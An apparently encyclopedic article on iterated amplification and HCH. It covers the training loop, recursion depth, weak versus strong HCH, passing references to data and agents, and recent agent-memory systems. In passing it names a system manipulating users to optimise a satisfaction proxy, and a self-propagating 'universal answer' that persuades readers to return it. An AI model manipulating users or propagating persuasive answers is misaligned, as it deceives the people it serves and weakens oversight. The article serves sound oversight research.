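# Recursive delegation and message-passing in iterated amplification

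## Iterated amplification and delegation by questions and answers

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge as a whole. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The next model learns to give the resulting answers directly, and the process repeats with the better model as helper. Paul Christiano was writing about the idea by January 2016. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, reported the first training results. In the simplest form of the scheme, the person and each helper exchange only text, with one answer returned for each question.

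### The problem: work that nobody can check

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is a way to score what the system does. A program can provide this signal for some tasks, such as by checking who won a game of Go, and a person can provide it for others, such as by labelling a photograph or judging how well a car drove. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with tasks that neither can score directly, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. No single person can do such a task or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Scoring each economic policy by the growth that follows would take years. In practice, developers tend to pick a short-term measure that correlates with the real goal, such as user-reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises this measure hard enough may learn to manipulate users.

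Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two definitions of it that describe different shortages. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe making effective use of limited human supervision, which is a shortage of attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) describe supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, which is a shortage of ability. Bodkin and colleagues expect the shortage of attention to cause problems first, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and human review is already falling behind the volume. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses another shortage of expertise, in which no single expert can verify the whole result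 and each can vouch only for a part.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for a supervision signal as good as one from a human overseer who understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited time to reflect on them. Its example is a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Iterated amplification is one of several proposals for working towards this target. Others are debate, in which models argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate other models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists all three as candidates. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, none is established practice, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

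### The training loop

Let H be the human and M the current model. Amplification means getting better answers by letting H use many calls to M on parts of a question, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the combined system. Distillation means training a model to give directly the answers that the slower Amp(M) gives. The scheme alternates the two. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, the cycle is roughly this:

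1. Draw a question Q from a chosen set of questions.
2. H writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help with Q, and M returns an answer A₁. H reads it, writes Q₂, and continues in this way up to a fixed number k of subquestions.
3. H reads the subanswers and writes A, the answer to Q.
4. M trains on many pairs (Q, A) until it can predict A from Q alone, with no H and no subquestions.
5. The improved M takes the place of the old one as helper, and the cycle starts again.

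H is the same person in every round, and only the model changes. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used it in place of H to produce most of the training pairs. They expected imitating H to take much less data than learning whole tasks, because H's part is easier.

The loop can start with an untrained M. At first M answers at random, so H ignores it and answers only the questions H can answer unaided. M learns to copy those simple answers. H can then split a slightly harder question into simple ones and get useful replies from M. M learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, begins instead with an assistant that already has nearly human-level abilities. This assumption makes the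 explanation easier to follow, but a reader commented under the post, citing a discussion with Christiano, that it is misleading.

The same post compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero's neural network proposes moves, and a tree search amplifies the network by calling it many times to find better moves. Training then distils the search into the network by teaching it to predict the moves the search will choose. Go has a score, but in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is how H splits the questions and weighs the replies. Suppose H must compare two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design serves its riders better, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Eventually H has to decide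 how much a cost today counts against a cost in thirty years, which is a value judgement that no fact settles. M is supposed to learn such judgements from the answers while it learns the skill.

This is also the basis of the hope for safety. A model that only imitates people is comparatively safe but no more capable than they are, whereas one that freely optimises a broad objective may become far more capable and pursue the wrong thing. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents the loop as a way to keep training narrow and imitative while what the model imitates keeps improving. For this to work, neither training nor combining many copies can introduce aims that the overseer lacks. Some people must also be capable enough to keep improving their results with better assistants, without hitting a ceiling.

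According to OpenAI's summary, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), H must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller components, for example by dividing the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. H must also be able to do very small instances of the task directly, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues point out that the splitting need not be efficient, since even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the result is still something to learn from.

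Some tasks seem to fail this requirement, even though it sounds easy to meet. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes recent work in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions brought out what a conversation was about, but once the task was split, they no longer addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In such a case, more helpers would not improve the result, because none of them is working on that question.

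### How recursion builds up over the rounds

Within any one round, delegation is only one layer deep. H calls M, and M answers without delegating further. The layers accumulate across rounds because M learned that answer from an earlier round, in which H also had helpers.

Write M₀ for the untrained model, M₁ for the model after one round, and so on, and suppose that each round of imitation is perfect. M₁ gives the answers of H working alone. M₂ gives the answers of H with helpers who each answer like H alone. M₃ gives the answers of H whose helpers have helpers. If H makes k calls each time, and s(t) is the number of people's work that stands behind one answer of Mₜ, then

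s(0) = 0 and s(t + 1) = 1 + k · s(t), which gives s(t) = (kᵗ − 1)/(k − 1).

With two calls per question this comes to 2ᵗ − 1, a figure that a commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also gives. With ten calls per question and ten rounds it is 1,111,111,111, even though H never makes more than ten calls on any question in any round. Carrying out the full tree by hand would take over a billion pieces of human work for a single answer. Distillation avoids this by replacing each finished subtree with one call to a model.

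Real imitation is imperfect, so the model learns the layers less cleanly. In 2018 experiments on small algorithmic puzzles, Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system scored slightly lower at each depth than the model did one depth below, because each correct answer at the greater depth depends on several correct answers at the lesser one.

The trained model doesn't need to have a tree-like structure inside it. Christiano and colleagues treat the hierarchy as a way to produce training data and expect the model to learn its own method of answering, perhaps solving as a whole a problem that H divided into parts. They consider this an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. We can therefore use the tree of people to work out what the model should output, but we can learn little from it about how the model produces that output.

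### HCH, the limit of the process

If the rounds went on forever and every imitation were perfect, training would settle at a model that another round leaves unchanged, so that M = Amp(M). This ideal is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it with a man called Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

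HCH is a definition that nobody can build. Hubinger notes that imitation reaches it only with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A developer can build something closer to what Christiano writes as HCHᴾ, which is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, where P is an actual prediction algorithm. This differs from P's prediction of HCH, for which P would have to predict the output of the whole infinite tree directly, with no observation to check the prediction against. For HCHᴾ, P predicts what a person would say after consulting P's own earlier predictions, and a developer can check this by observing a real person doing so. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to be generally less accurate than P's prediction of HCH but easier to implement. HCHᴾ also cannot be more capable than P, and he guesses that it will probably be less capable.

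Discussions of HCH often confuse two meanings of "agent". One is the base agent, the single human-level worker at each point of the tree, who has H's knowledge and habits and a limited time to work. The other is the whole system that produces the answer at the top. The base agent stays at human level, but the whole system may become superhuman, in the way that a large firm can design an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone. In training, the distilled model stands in for the whole system. When H sends a subquestion to M₈, the reply is meant to match the answer an eight-layer tree of people would have given. H is by then coordinating assistants more capable than H, although the tree that defines their answers contains only people like H.

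Hubinger argues in favour of the scheme that since the limit consists entirely of humans, and developers can control what those humans do, they should be able to ensure that all the optimising comes from people. He grants that the people in the tree might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. The main doubt about the scheme concerns its ability. The tree can do only what many small pieces of human thought add up to, and if some hard problems need a flash of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce, the trained model will lack it too.

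Opinions differ widely on how much they add up to. In a comment under Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed giving each person one day to think and up to ten queries to the next level, with ten levels. This is the billion-person tree worked out above, which totals about three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could pass references to data, and added that most people are less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it pointed out that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano did not answer this in the thread, and it is a serious difficulty because nobody in the tree works for longer than a day. If the tree as a whole is to master calculus, the mastery has to exist in the pattern of questions and answers rather than in any one person's head.

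### Weak HCH: finite text and nothing else

Hugh's machine takes questions and gives answers. In weak HCH, both must be finite text. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* formally defines the set of possible questions and the set of possible answers as all finite strings of natural language. It also assumes that H works in polynomial time, meaning that the time H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This also limits the length of H's answers, since writing takes time.

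In weak HCH, the caller sends one string to a fresh copy of H, which has H's general knowledge but knows nothing about the task beyond that string. The copy may make calls of the same kind before returning one string to the caller. The copy is then gone, so no later call can reach it, and anything it worked out but did not include in its reply is lost.

Rafael Harth observes in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* that one still has to choose who the human is and how long each copy gets to think. Under the definition, a copy's thinking time doesn't include the time its helpers spend working, because otherwise the whole infinite tree would have to finish within the time given to the person at the top.

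Christiano's original definition describes weak HCH, but many writers now use "HCH" to mean strong HCH, in which messages may contain references to data and agents.

### A multiplication, worked through

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied how people divide reasoning tasks, illustrates weak HCH with a sum. In Ought's version, H is a worker who has 15 minutes for each short task. The worker sees a workspace with three fields: the question, a body that fills with subquestions and their answers, and a space for the reply.

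The question is "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker at the top asks three subquestions, each of which goes to a separate copy of H with a workspace of its own:

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is 300 * 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 * 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

The worker then finishes by copying 1,761,669 into the reply. The worker needed no helper for the remaining product, 1 × 5019, so 5019 appears directly in the addition. A helper who finds 300 × 5019 too hard can also delegate, asking for 3 × 5019 and appending two zeros to the answer, 15,057.

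This small example has the main features of the scheme. The helper who computes 50 × 5019 does not know that the larger problem involves 351. The helper who adds the three numbers does not know that they are parts of a product, and so could not notice if one were missing. Only the worker at the top knows how the subproblems fit together. Every message whose recipient needs the number 5019 must include it in full, which is easy with only four digits.

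Stopping the clock is difficult in practice with real people, because a person who waits for helpers goes on thinking. Ought considers only pausing the worker's timer, but rejects this because it gives the worker extra time. The worker could instead write a simple program beforehand for combining the answers, but then couldn't react to what the answers contain. Ought prefers to pause the timer and hand the workspace to a new person after each subquestion. The new person has only the written workspace, so workers must be able to write notes in it.

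### Iteration: workers in sequence

Notes suggest a different way to use many short periods of work, and Ought sets it beside recursion. Let f(x, n) be a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H. With iteration, the calls form a line. For n = 3 the procedure is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which one reads from the inside out. A worker receives the task, the information that two calls remain, and an empty starting note, and writes down some progress. The next worker receives the same task, a count of one and that note, and revises it. The last, with no calls remaining, turns the note into the answer. On the multiplication, the opening note might read "300 × 5019 = 1,505,700; still to do: 51 × 5019", and the successors would finish from there.

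With recursion, H receives the task together with the right to call further instances of H, up to a shared limit of n calls:

f(x, n) = H(x, H limited to n)

Every worker in the line sees the whole task, which helps them keep sight of its purpose. But everything the group has learned must fit in a single note, short enough for one person to read and write in 15 minutes. Even though a thousand workers in sequence can think for 250 hours, each can use only as much of the earlier work as fits in that note. In the tree, each branch works on its own piece and passes up only its conclusions, so nobody has to keep track of everything. The branches can also run at the same time. However, a helper sees only their own piece, so if it was badly chosen, the mistake carries through to every level below.

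Recursion can also simulate iteration. A worker puts the task and the notes so far into one subquestion, asks a helper to continue, and returns the helper's answer. The tree of calls is then a single chain.

### Why the delegation has to stop somewhere

That last move shows how delegation can go wrong. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Richard_Kennaway asked how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will the copy's copy. Vaniver agreed that if Hugh passes questions on unchanged, the result is an infinite series of copies, none of which does any work. Vaniver said Hugh can avoid this by answering each question himself when he can, and otherwise dividing it and asking the machine about each part.

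Kennaway then explained that the habit is safe if every question Hugh sends on is smaller than the one he received, in an ordering that is well-founded, meaning that a chain of ever smaller questions cannot go on forever. In the multiplication, a question's size can be the number of non-zero digits in the number on the left. The number 351 has three, while 300 and 50 have one each, and a product with a single such digit is easy enough to do directly. Questions about politics or medicine have no such count, so H has to judge whether a subquestion really is easier.

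Without a guarantee of this kind, HCH is not uniquely defined. Suppose that H answers some question Q by asking the machine Q and repeating the reply. The definition then requires only that the machine's answer to Q equal itself, so any string satisfies it. cousin_it described a more worrying case, a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to return that same answer. It would be consistent with the definition at every level of the tree. Christiano conceded that when the queries are not well-founded, specifying H leaves a whole class of solutions, and that excluding the bad ones takes further work.

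Sensible questions can also form a circle, when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggests that Hugh include in each message either a count of how many times the question has been subdivided or the full list of questions above it. Vaniver also suggests letting a copy who is stuck report that it made no progress. Ought instead caps the total number of calls and has each worker give every helper a share of the remaining calls, so the process stops even when H splits a question badly, though the answer may be poor. Training in a fixed number of rounds has a similar effect. The answers of M₅ rest on at most five layers of people, and if each of them merely passes a question down, it reaches the untrained M₀, which returns noise.

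Kennaway also objected that if Hugh must do the rest of the work himself, the machine seems to give him the same answer he would have reached alone, only sooner. This is right for a question that Hugh could finish in a week. But the scheme is for questions that would take him thousands of years, so he would not live to answer them alone. Each copy also starts fresh and knows only what somebody wrote down for it, so the copies together are not equivalent to one Hugh with a very long life.

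### Where plain text runs out

Weak HCH cannot do some tasks, however many copies it has. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million items. Each step is intellectually easy, and the work can be split by sorting two halves separately and merging them. But in weak HCH a person can pass something on only by copying it out. The worker at the top has 15 minutes and would need more than eleven days to read the list as text at one item per second. The worker also could not write out half a million items for a helper or return the sorted list.

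The rule of one question and one answer also makes it hard to ask follow-up questions. Suppose a worker asks for the size of an American football field, gets a figure, and then wants to ask "What about a soccer field?" In weak HCH that message goes to a fresh copy who hasn't seen the earlier exchange and can't tell what is being asked, so the worker has to write out the full question. This is a small nuisance for a football field, but a bigger problem when a helper has spent its time on a long contract and its reply contains an ambiguous sentence. The caller can paste the question and reply into a new message, but the new copy has to rebuild the helper's understanding of the contract from the beginning. Strong HCH removes this restriction by letting a caller consult the same agent again.

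Finally, copies in different branches cannot see one another's work. Vaniver imagines Hugh trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. He could do it if he had the lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each to a copy. The copy with A finds that it needs three smaller lemmas and delegates those in turn, and so on down the tree. The same lemma may be needed in many places, so copies could prove it thousands of times without being able to learn that another copy already has. A stored table of past questions and answers would save some of this work, but only when copies that need the same lemma ask for it in the same words.

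## Passing references to data

A worker who cannot copy out a million items can instead pass on a short reference to them. The next worker can look up the items or pass the reference on without reading them. Paul Christiano's February 2016 post *Approval-directed algorithm learning* describes a small programming model built around such references, called annotated functional programming. In approval-directed training, a system learns to take the steps that a human reviewer would approve of, so each step had to be small enough for one person to understand and judge.

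### Terms, views and registers

Every piece of data in the model is a term. A term has a constructor, which is a phrase that can have gaps, called slots, and each slot holds another term. The constructor "the list with first element ___ and remaining elements ___" has two slots, and "the empty list" has none. Because terms can nest, a handful of constructors is enough to represent a book or a company's accounts.

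An agent sees a term only as a view, which is the constructor's text with a reference in each slot. The view of a list of contracts might read "the list with first element [#1] and remaining elements [#2]". This view is equally short whether the list has three contracts or three million.

Each agent has five to seven registers, with room for one view in each, and can see nothing else. At every step the agent takes one of five actions:

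- Examine: the agent picks a reference from one of its registers and gets a view of the term behind it. This expands only one layer, so the references inside that term stay closed.
- Query: the agent composes a new term from text and any references it holds, and a fresh agent starts work with that term as its question. The answer arrives in one of the first agent's registers.
- Return: the agent composes a term as its answer and stops.
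- Clear: the agent empties a register to make room. The term itself survives, and anyone else who holds a reference to it can still use it.
- No-op: the agent does nothing, and the registers stay as they were.

Ought gets much the same effect with square brackets. If a worker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker receives "What is #1 * #2?". That worker can open either reference to see the number, or ask someone else "Is #1 equal to 1?" without learning what #1 is. Ought built a web app called Mosaic in which people could answer questions this way (Ought, 2018).

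### Counting a list without reading it

Suppose somebody has a list of three contracts, each hundreds of pages long, and wants to know how many there are. In the version below, which adapts an example of Ought's, replies arrive as unopened references, and each worker's references are numbered from #1. The first worker receives "What is the length of [#1]?" and does the following:

1. Examine #1. The view is "the list with first element [#2] and remaining elements [#3]".
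2. Query: "What is the length of [#3]?" The reply is [#4].
3. Query: "What number is one more than [#4]?" The reply is [#5].
4. Return [#5].

The second query in this list goes to a worker who only adds. The first goes to a worker in the same position as the first one, but with a shorter list, and so on until the list runs out:

| Worker | What #1 stands for | View on examining #1 | References passed on unread | Number behind the reply |
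|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three contracts | First element [#2], remaining elements [#3] | #3, #4, #5 | 3 |
| Second | The last two | First element [#2], remaining elements [#3] | #3, #4, #5 | 2 |
| Third | The last one | First element [#2], remaining elements [#3] | #3, #4, #5 | 1 |
| Fourth | No contracts | The empty list | None | 0 |

Three more workers do the additions. Each examines the number behind their own #1. A worker who sees "2", for example, returns "3". Altogether, seven workers take 20 actions. Nobody opens a contract, because #2 stays closed throughout. The first worker doesn't know the number they return. Only the person who asked the question expands the reply and reads it.

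### A million items

The same steps work for a list of any length. With n items, each worker who finds an item takes four actions, each addition takes two, and the worker who finds the empty list takes two, for a total of 6n + 2. A list of a million items therefore takes 6,000,002 actions by 2,000,001 workers. The number of workers grows with the list, but no worker takes more than four actions or needs more than four registers.

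A list of a million items in this form makes the workers wait for one another in a chain a million long. A better form is "the list [#1] followed by the list [#2]", with each half split again in the same way. Twenty layers of halving are then enough, and workers on different halves can run at the same time.

Sorting becomes possible too. The worker at the top examines the list, asks one helper for a sorted version of [#1] and another for a sorted version of [#2], asks a third to merge the two replies, and returns the result. This takes the worker five actions, without reading any item. A worker who merges two sorted lists finds the first element of each, asks which is smaller, asks another worker to merge the rest, and returns "the list with first element [#6] and remaining elements [#7]". Together, the workers still make up to about 19 million comparisons.

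Language models with tools now work in a similar way. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) gave a model two chemistry tools. One computes a molecule's electronic grid, a block of 2,097,152 numbers, and the other searches for molecules with similar grids. When the first tool put its output straight into the model's context, the run failed because the output far exceeded the model's input limit. The researchers then wrapped each tool so that large outputs went into storage and the model received only a path to them. The model passed this path to the second tool, and the wrapper replaced it with the numbers. Over 50 runs, the task used an average of 1,234 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with an estimated 20.8 million if the grid were written out.

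References are not always cheaper, however. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 answer questions about graphs of paper citations, giving it either the whole graph in the prompt or a reference it could use to inspect parts of the graph. Below 100 nodes, copying the graph was generally faster and cheaper, because each inspection through a reference requires another call to the model. Above 1,000 nodes, the copied graph did not fit in the context window, so the model could not answer any query, while the version with references still worked.

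### Why nothing changes once created

In Christiano's model, terms are immutable. If a worker asks for [#1] in alphabetical order, the reply is a reference to a new list, and #1 still refers to the unsorted one. The new list can contain references to the same contracts as the old one, so nobody has to copy them.

Terms are immutable to make each worker's steps easier to review. If workers instead shared numbered memory cells and one of them wrote 2 into cell 40, a reviewer judging that step would have to know who else was going to read the cell, when they would read it, and what they would take the number to mean. The worker's registers don't contain this information. With immutable terms, a step can affect others only through the question it sends or the answer it returns, so the reviewer can check whether the reply answers the question, assuming that the replies the worker received were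 correct. Ought similarly describes the worker's duty as returning whatever is most helpful to the agent that started the worker.

Checking the list example is then like a proof by induction. If the reply for the shorter list is right and the worker adds one to it, the reply for the longer list is right too. Immutability also helps prevent endless delegation. A new term can refer only to terms that already exist, so no list can contain itself, and a worker who always delegates the remaining elements must eventually reach the empty list.

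A reviewer who checks a single merging step sees "the list with first element [#6] and remaining elements [#7]" and has to trust that [#7] is sorted. Verifying this requires a separate review of the steps that produced [#7], which takes a lot of work for a long list. Even if reviewers approve every step, the workers may have split up the problem badly.

### How much room the design leaves

Christiano argued that if the whole computation must keep the aims of the agents inside it, departing much from immutable data would make the scheme much uglier. He acknowledged that a wide range of models of computation seem equally suitable at first, since many can run the same programs. But programs that change data in place each have their own conventions about who may change what, and the agent at the start of the process would need to know those conventions already. If data never changes, that agent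 needs only a sense of what makes an answer accurate and helpful.

Ought's list of variants suggests that there is more room for changing data than this. In one variant, a workspace has named registers, and a new result can overwrite an old one. Only the people who work on that workspace can see the change, so a reviewer can still judge it there. However, a successor sees only the latest revision, not the earlier ones. In another variant, workspaces stay open after they have sent a reply. If someone later improves the reply, the system passes the new version to the workspace that asked for it and marks that workspace as stale, so that another worker will revisit it. This changes an answer after the fact, but the change follows the same path as the original answer. The difficulty is that an algorithm has to decide which of the many open workspaces to work on next, and it is unclear how to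 share out a budget when no task is ever finished.

Ought's third variant deals with things that change, such as a conversation with a user. The worker holds a token that nobody can copy. A worker who passes the token to a helper gives it up, and sending the user a message uses up the token and returns the user's reply with a new one. Only one worker at a time can affect the conversation, so a reviewer doesn't have to consider what other workers are doing to it.

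All three variants allow something to change, but only in a place or along a path that the reviewer can know about. This requirement is the part of Christiano's claim that still holds, and immutable data is the simplest way to meet it.

Nightjar, a system by Cheng and colleagues, is a harder test because it lets a language model edit the objects of a running Python program in place. On 25 small programs written for the purpose, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 85% of the checks with Nightjar, against 78% when a programmer wrote the code that carried data to and from the model. GPT-4.1 passed 78% and 74%. The researchers found few wrong edits among the failures and many plain errors of reasoning. Training on large amounts of Python code has evidently taught these models enough of its conventions to change data sensibly, which weakens the argument that nobody could supply those conventions at the start.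 The method does depend on the model having learned them, since a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, passed 40% with Nightjar and 68% without it.

These tests use one model and measure whether the program ends up right. They don't address Christiano's question, which was whether a reviewer could approve a single step among thousands of workers' steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that direct access to a program's memory removes the isolation that older designs provide, and that Nightjar's safeguards are incomplete. They suggest single ownership, under which an object has one owner at a time, as one way to restore some of that isolation. Ought's uncopyable token works on the same principle.

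### One decision for many values

References also let a system reuse one decision in many cases. In a May 2018 talk, Ought described H as a fixed rule that maps what is visible in a workspace to an action. A system can therefore record, or cache, the action H took in each situation and repeat it whenever the same situation comes up. If H acted without expanding a reference, the cached action applies whatever value the reference points to, because H would have seen the same text.

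The first three workers in the table show this, since they see identical text at every step. Their work consists of four decisions, and the worker with the empty list adds a fifth, which is to return zero. Once the system has recorded these five decisions, H never again has to decide how to count a list, whatever its contents or length.

Additions are different, because the worker who adds one to a number opens it and reads it. Each number is a new situation, so a list of a million items would need a million separate decisions. The solution is to put the number behind references too, as "the number with last digit [#2] and other digits [#3]". A worker then looks only at the last digit. If it is below 9, they add one to it and leave [#3] closed, and if it is 9, they write 0 and ask someone else to add one to [#3]. With this method, 14 decisions cover every addition, and 19 cover counting any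 list.

Ought (2018) tried caching on a larger scale in Affable, a prototype that Derek Elkins wrote. Elkins answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" by hand for two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Using the recorded actions, Affable could then evaluate all later expressions without human help, including ones that compute powers of numbers and ones whose evaluation never finishes. Elkins could also print the recorded actions as readable code and check them. This is close to the best possible case for caching, since evaluating such an expression means applying a few fixed rules to its form, without needing to know what it is about.

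Nightjar has a cache too, which reuses a stored response when the model has taken exactly the same steps and seen the same results before. The cache stops helping once the model reads an input it hasn't seen before. With Sonnet 4, it reduced the average running time from 75.8 to 70.6 seconds. Showing the model the values of the relevant variables at the outset, rather than hiding them, reduced the average much more, to 25.9 seconds, because the model no longer needed steps to look them up. But each value shown also makes the situation more specific, and so less likely to match an earlier one. Hiding data is worthwhile when the same kind of step recurs often, as it does in a tree of a million workers.

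A simple cache still depends on people asking in the same words, so Ought suggests training a model to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. The system also repeats any poor decision H makes wherever the same situation occurs.

### References, summaries and shared memory

A reference, unlike a summary, gives access to the whole original. Someone with a reference to a contract can open it and find a clause that a summary left out. Labate and colleagues chose references because a search for similar molecules needs the complete grid.

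*CADOC* (Yao, Zhou and Xu, 2026) tested the same idea on the history that an AI agent builds up over many tasks. The system replaces old files and tool outputs with small cards. Each card gives an object's type, source and version but no summary, and the agent can use it to retrieve the exact version it saw, even if the file has since changed. On three sets of tasks, the cards reduced the cost of the agent's input by 34% to 47%. With the cards, the agent solved 36 of 89 tasks, 29 of 50 and 10 of 18, compared with 38, 31 and 10 with the full history. These differences are small and come from one run each, so they don't settle whether hiding the originals makes the agent slightly less successful.

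A bare reference, however, gives the agent little reason to open it. In Christiano's model the constructor's text helps, since a worker who reads "the lease between [#1] and [#2]" knows roughly what is inside. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a system that goes further by replacing each archived block with a reference and a summary, while keeping the exact text in storage. The summary can then omit details, as long as it includes enough for the agent to know when to look.

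Shared memory that anyone can edit poses another problem, because the data behind a reference can change. Suppose one agent reads that a project has £100 left, and then another agent spends £60 of it. As *CoAgent* (2026) points out, the first agent's context still contains the old figure, and the agent will keep reasoning from it. An immutable reference, such as "the balance on Monday morning", avoids part of this problem because it stays correct, but an agent that needs today's balance still has to know to ask for it.

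Systems in current use often lack rules for this. *CoAgent*'s problem arises wherever agents work side by side, yet according to *S-Bus* (2026), three common multi-agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent may write to shared text. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) finds no explicit rules for simultaneous edits in MemGPT and Letta, which give agents lasting memories they can edit. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) reported that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) could cite a first formal hierarchy of such definitions, with machine-checked proofs.

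*S-Bus* also proposes a remedy, a software layer that checks each write for conflicts with what other agents have written since the writer last read the data. This can catch edits based on an outdated reading. *S-Bus* acknowledges that the check doesn't determine whether the edited text still makes sense, which depends on the model. This is close to Christiano's original worry about cell 40, that a write can succeed even though its content is wrong.

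Some designers accept these risks for convenience. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) lets a model work directly on live objects in a running program, and some related systems store even the model's own prompt as a variable.

### The reading that remains

Passing a reference to data only postpones reading it. In the chemistry example, the search tool, not the model, read the two million numbers. If the user had asked something about the grid that required the model's own judgement, the path would not have been enough. Labate and colleagues leave it to future work to let the agent read selected parts of what it has stored. Counting contracts is easy to delegate because the answer doesn't depend on their contents, but someone has to open #2 to find out whether any of the three allows the landlord to raise the rent.

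Ought observes that references let a worker ask why the protagonist of a long novel crashed the car, and let other workers open the book a piece at a time. But the workers still have to know which pieces matter. Ought illustrates this kind of reading with the opening of *Atlas Shrugged*, using one reference per sentence. The first sentence is "Who is John Galt?" and the third begins "The bum had said it simply". A worker who opens only the third can't tell what "it" was. They could ask for the two earlier sentences, which would take a few more steps, but they would first have to notice that they need them.

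## Passing references to agents

In weak HCH, a helper is no longer available after one reply. Strong HCH allows messages to contain references to agents as well as to data, and a caller can consult the same agent again. For example, a worker who sees only the third sentence of a novel could ask an agent who has already read the first two what "it" means.

### Versions of an agent

In weak HCH, H starts a helper and gives it a question in a single step, while strong HCH makes these separate steps. In Ought's notation, H first creates an agent and receives a reference to it, @1, much as #1 refers to a piece of data. H then sends @1 the question about the size of a football field. The answer comes back with a new reference, @2, to the agent as it is after this exchange. The agent at @2 remembers the question and its own reply, so H can ask it "What about a soccer field?" and be understood.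 That reply comes with another new reference, @3.

The reference @1 still refers to an agent that has received no messages. If H sends the soccer question there, the agent won't know what H is asking. @1, @2 and @3 are versions of one agent, and H can write to any of them any number of times. Agents are therefore immutable, like the lists in the previous section. Creating one takes almost no work, since every new agent starts in the same blank state and H only needs a reference to it.

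If a helper reads a long contract and returns an ambiguous sentence, H can ask that helper what the sentence meant, and nobody has to read the contract again. H can also fork an agent, which means sending different messages to the same version of it. Suppose @7 has read a lease. H asks @7 whether clause 12 allows a rent increase, then asks @7, rather than the version that just answered, whether clause 12 forbids one. The agent cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because at @7 it has not yet answered the first question. If it says yes both times, H knows not to rely on its reading.

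### Introducing agents to one another

Since a message can contain references to agents, H can put two agents in touch without carrying messages between them. In Ought's example, H tells one agent to let two others debate a question and return a list of their arguments. With a lease as the subject, H could arrange it like this:

| H's message | Sent to | What H receives |
|---|---|---|
| "Read the lease [#1] and prepare to argue for the tenant." | @1 | "Ready", and @2 |
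| "Read the lease [#1] and prepare to argue for the landlord." | @1 | "Ready", and @3 |
| "Let [@2] and [@3] debate whether [#1] allows a rent increase, and return a list of their arguments." | @1 | A list, #2, and @4 |

All three agents are forks of the same blank agent. The chair asks the tenant's advocate for an argument, passes it to the landlord's advocate, and continues with the newest version of each. H sees none of these exchanges, but can afterwards ask the chair, now at @4, which argument went unanswered. H can also go back to @2 and ask how the tenant's advocate judged the case before hearing the other side.

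In weak HCH, H would have to relay every argument, and each turn would go to a new copy of H who hadn't read the lease. References to data would let H pass on the arguments without reproducing them, but each new copy would still have to open the lease and the earlier arguments.

An agent can also set the standard that other agents use to compare things. One of Christiano's sample messages asks for the smallest element of a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is an agent that can judge which of two things is larger. The worker searching the list doesn't need to know what "larger" means. If [blue] has interviewed a family about where they want to live, the same steps will rank flats for them. The merging procedure from the previous section also works unchanged, with every comparison going to [blue].

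### Two descriptions of strong HCH

Christiano and Ought both describe strong HCH in this functional style, in which a message never alters an existing agent. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu (2018) describes a looser design, in which agents communicate directly and can read and write a shared external memory. According to the FAQ, Christiano has no major disagreements with it, although he might have expressed many small points differently. Zhu's version is therefore unlikely to be a plain misreading, but the two designs behave differently when agents work in parallel.

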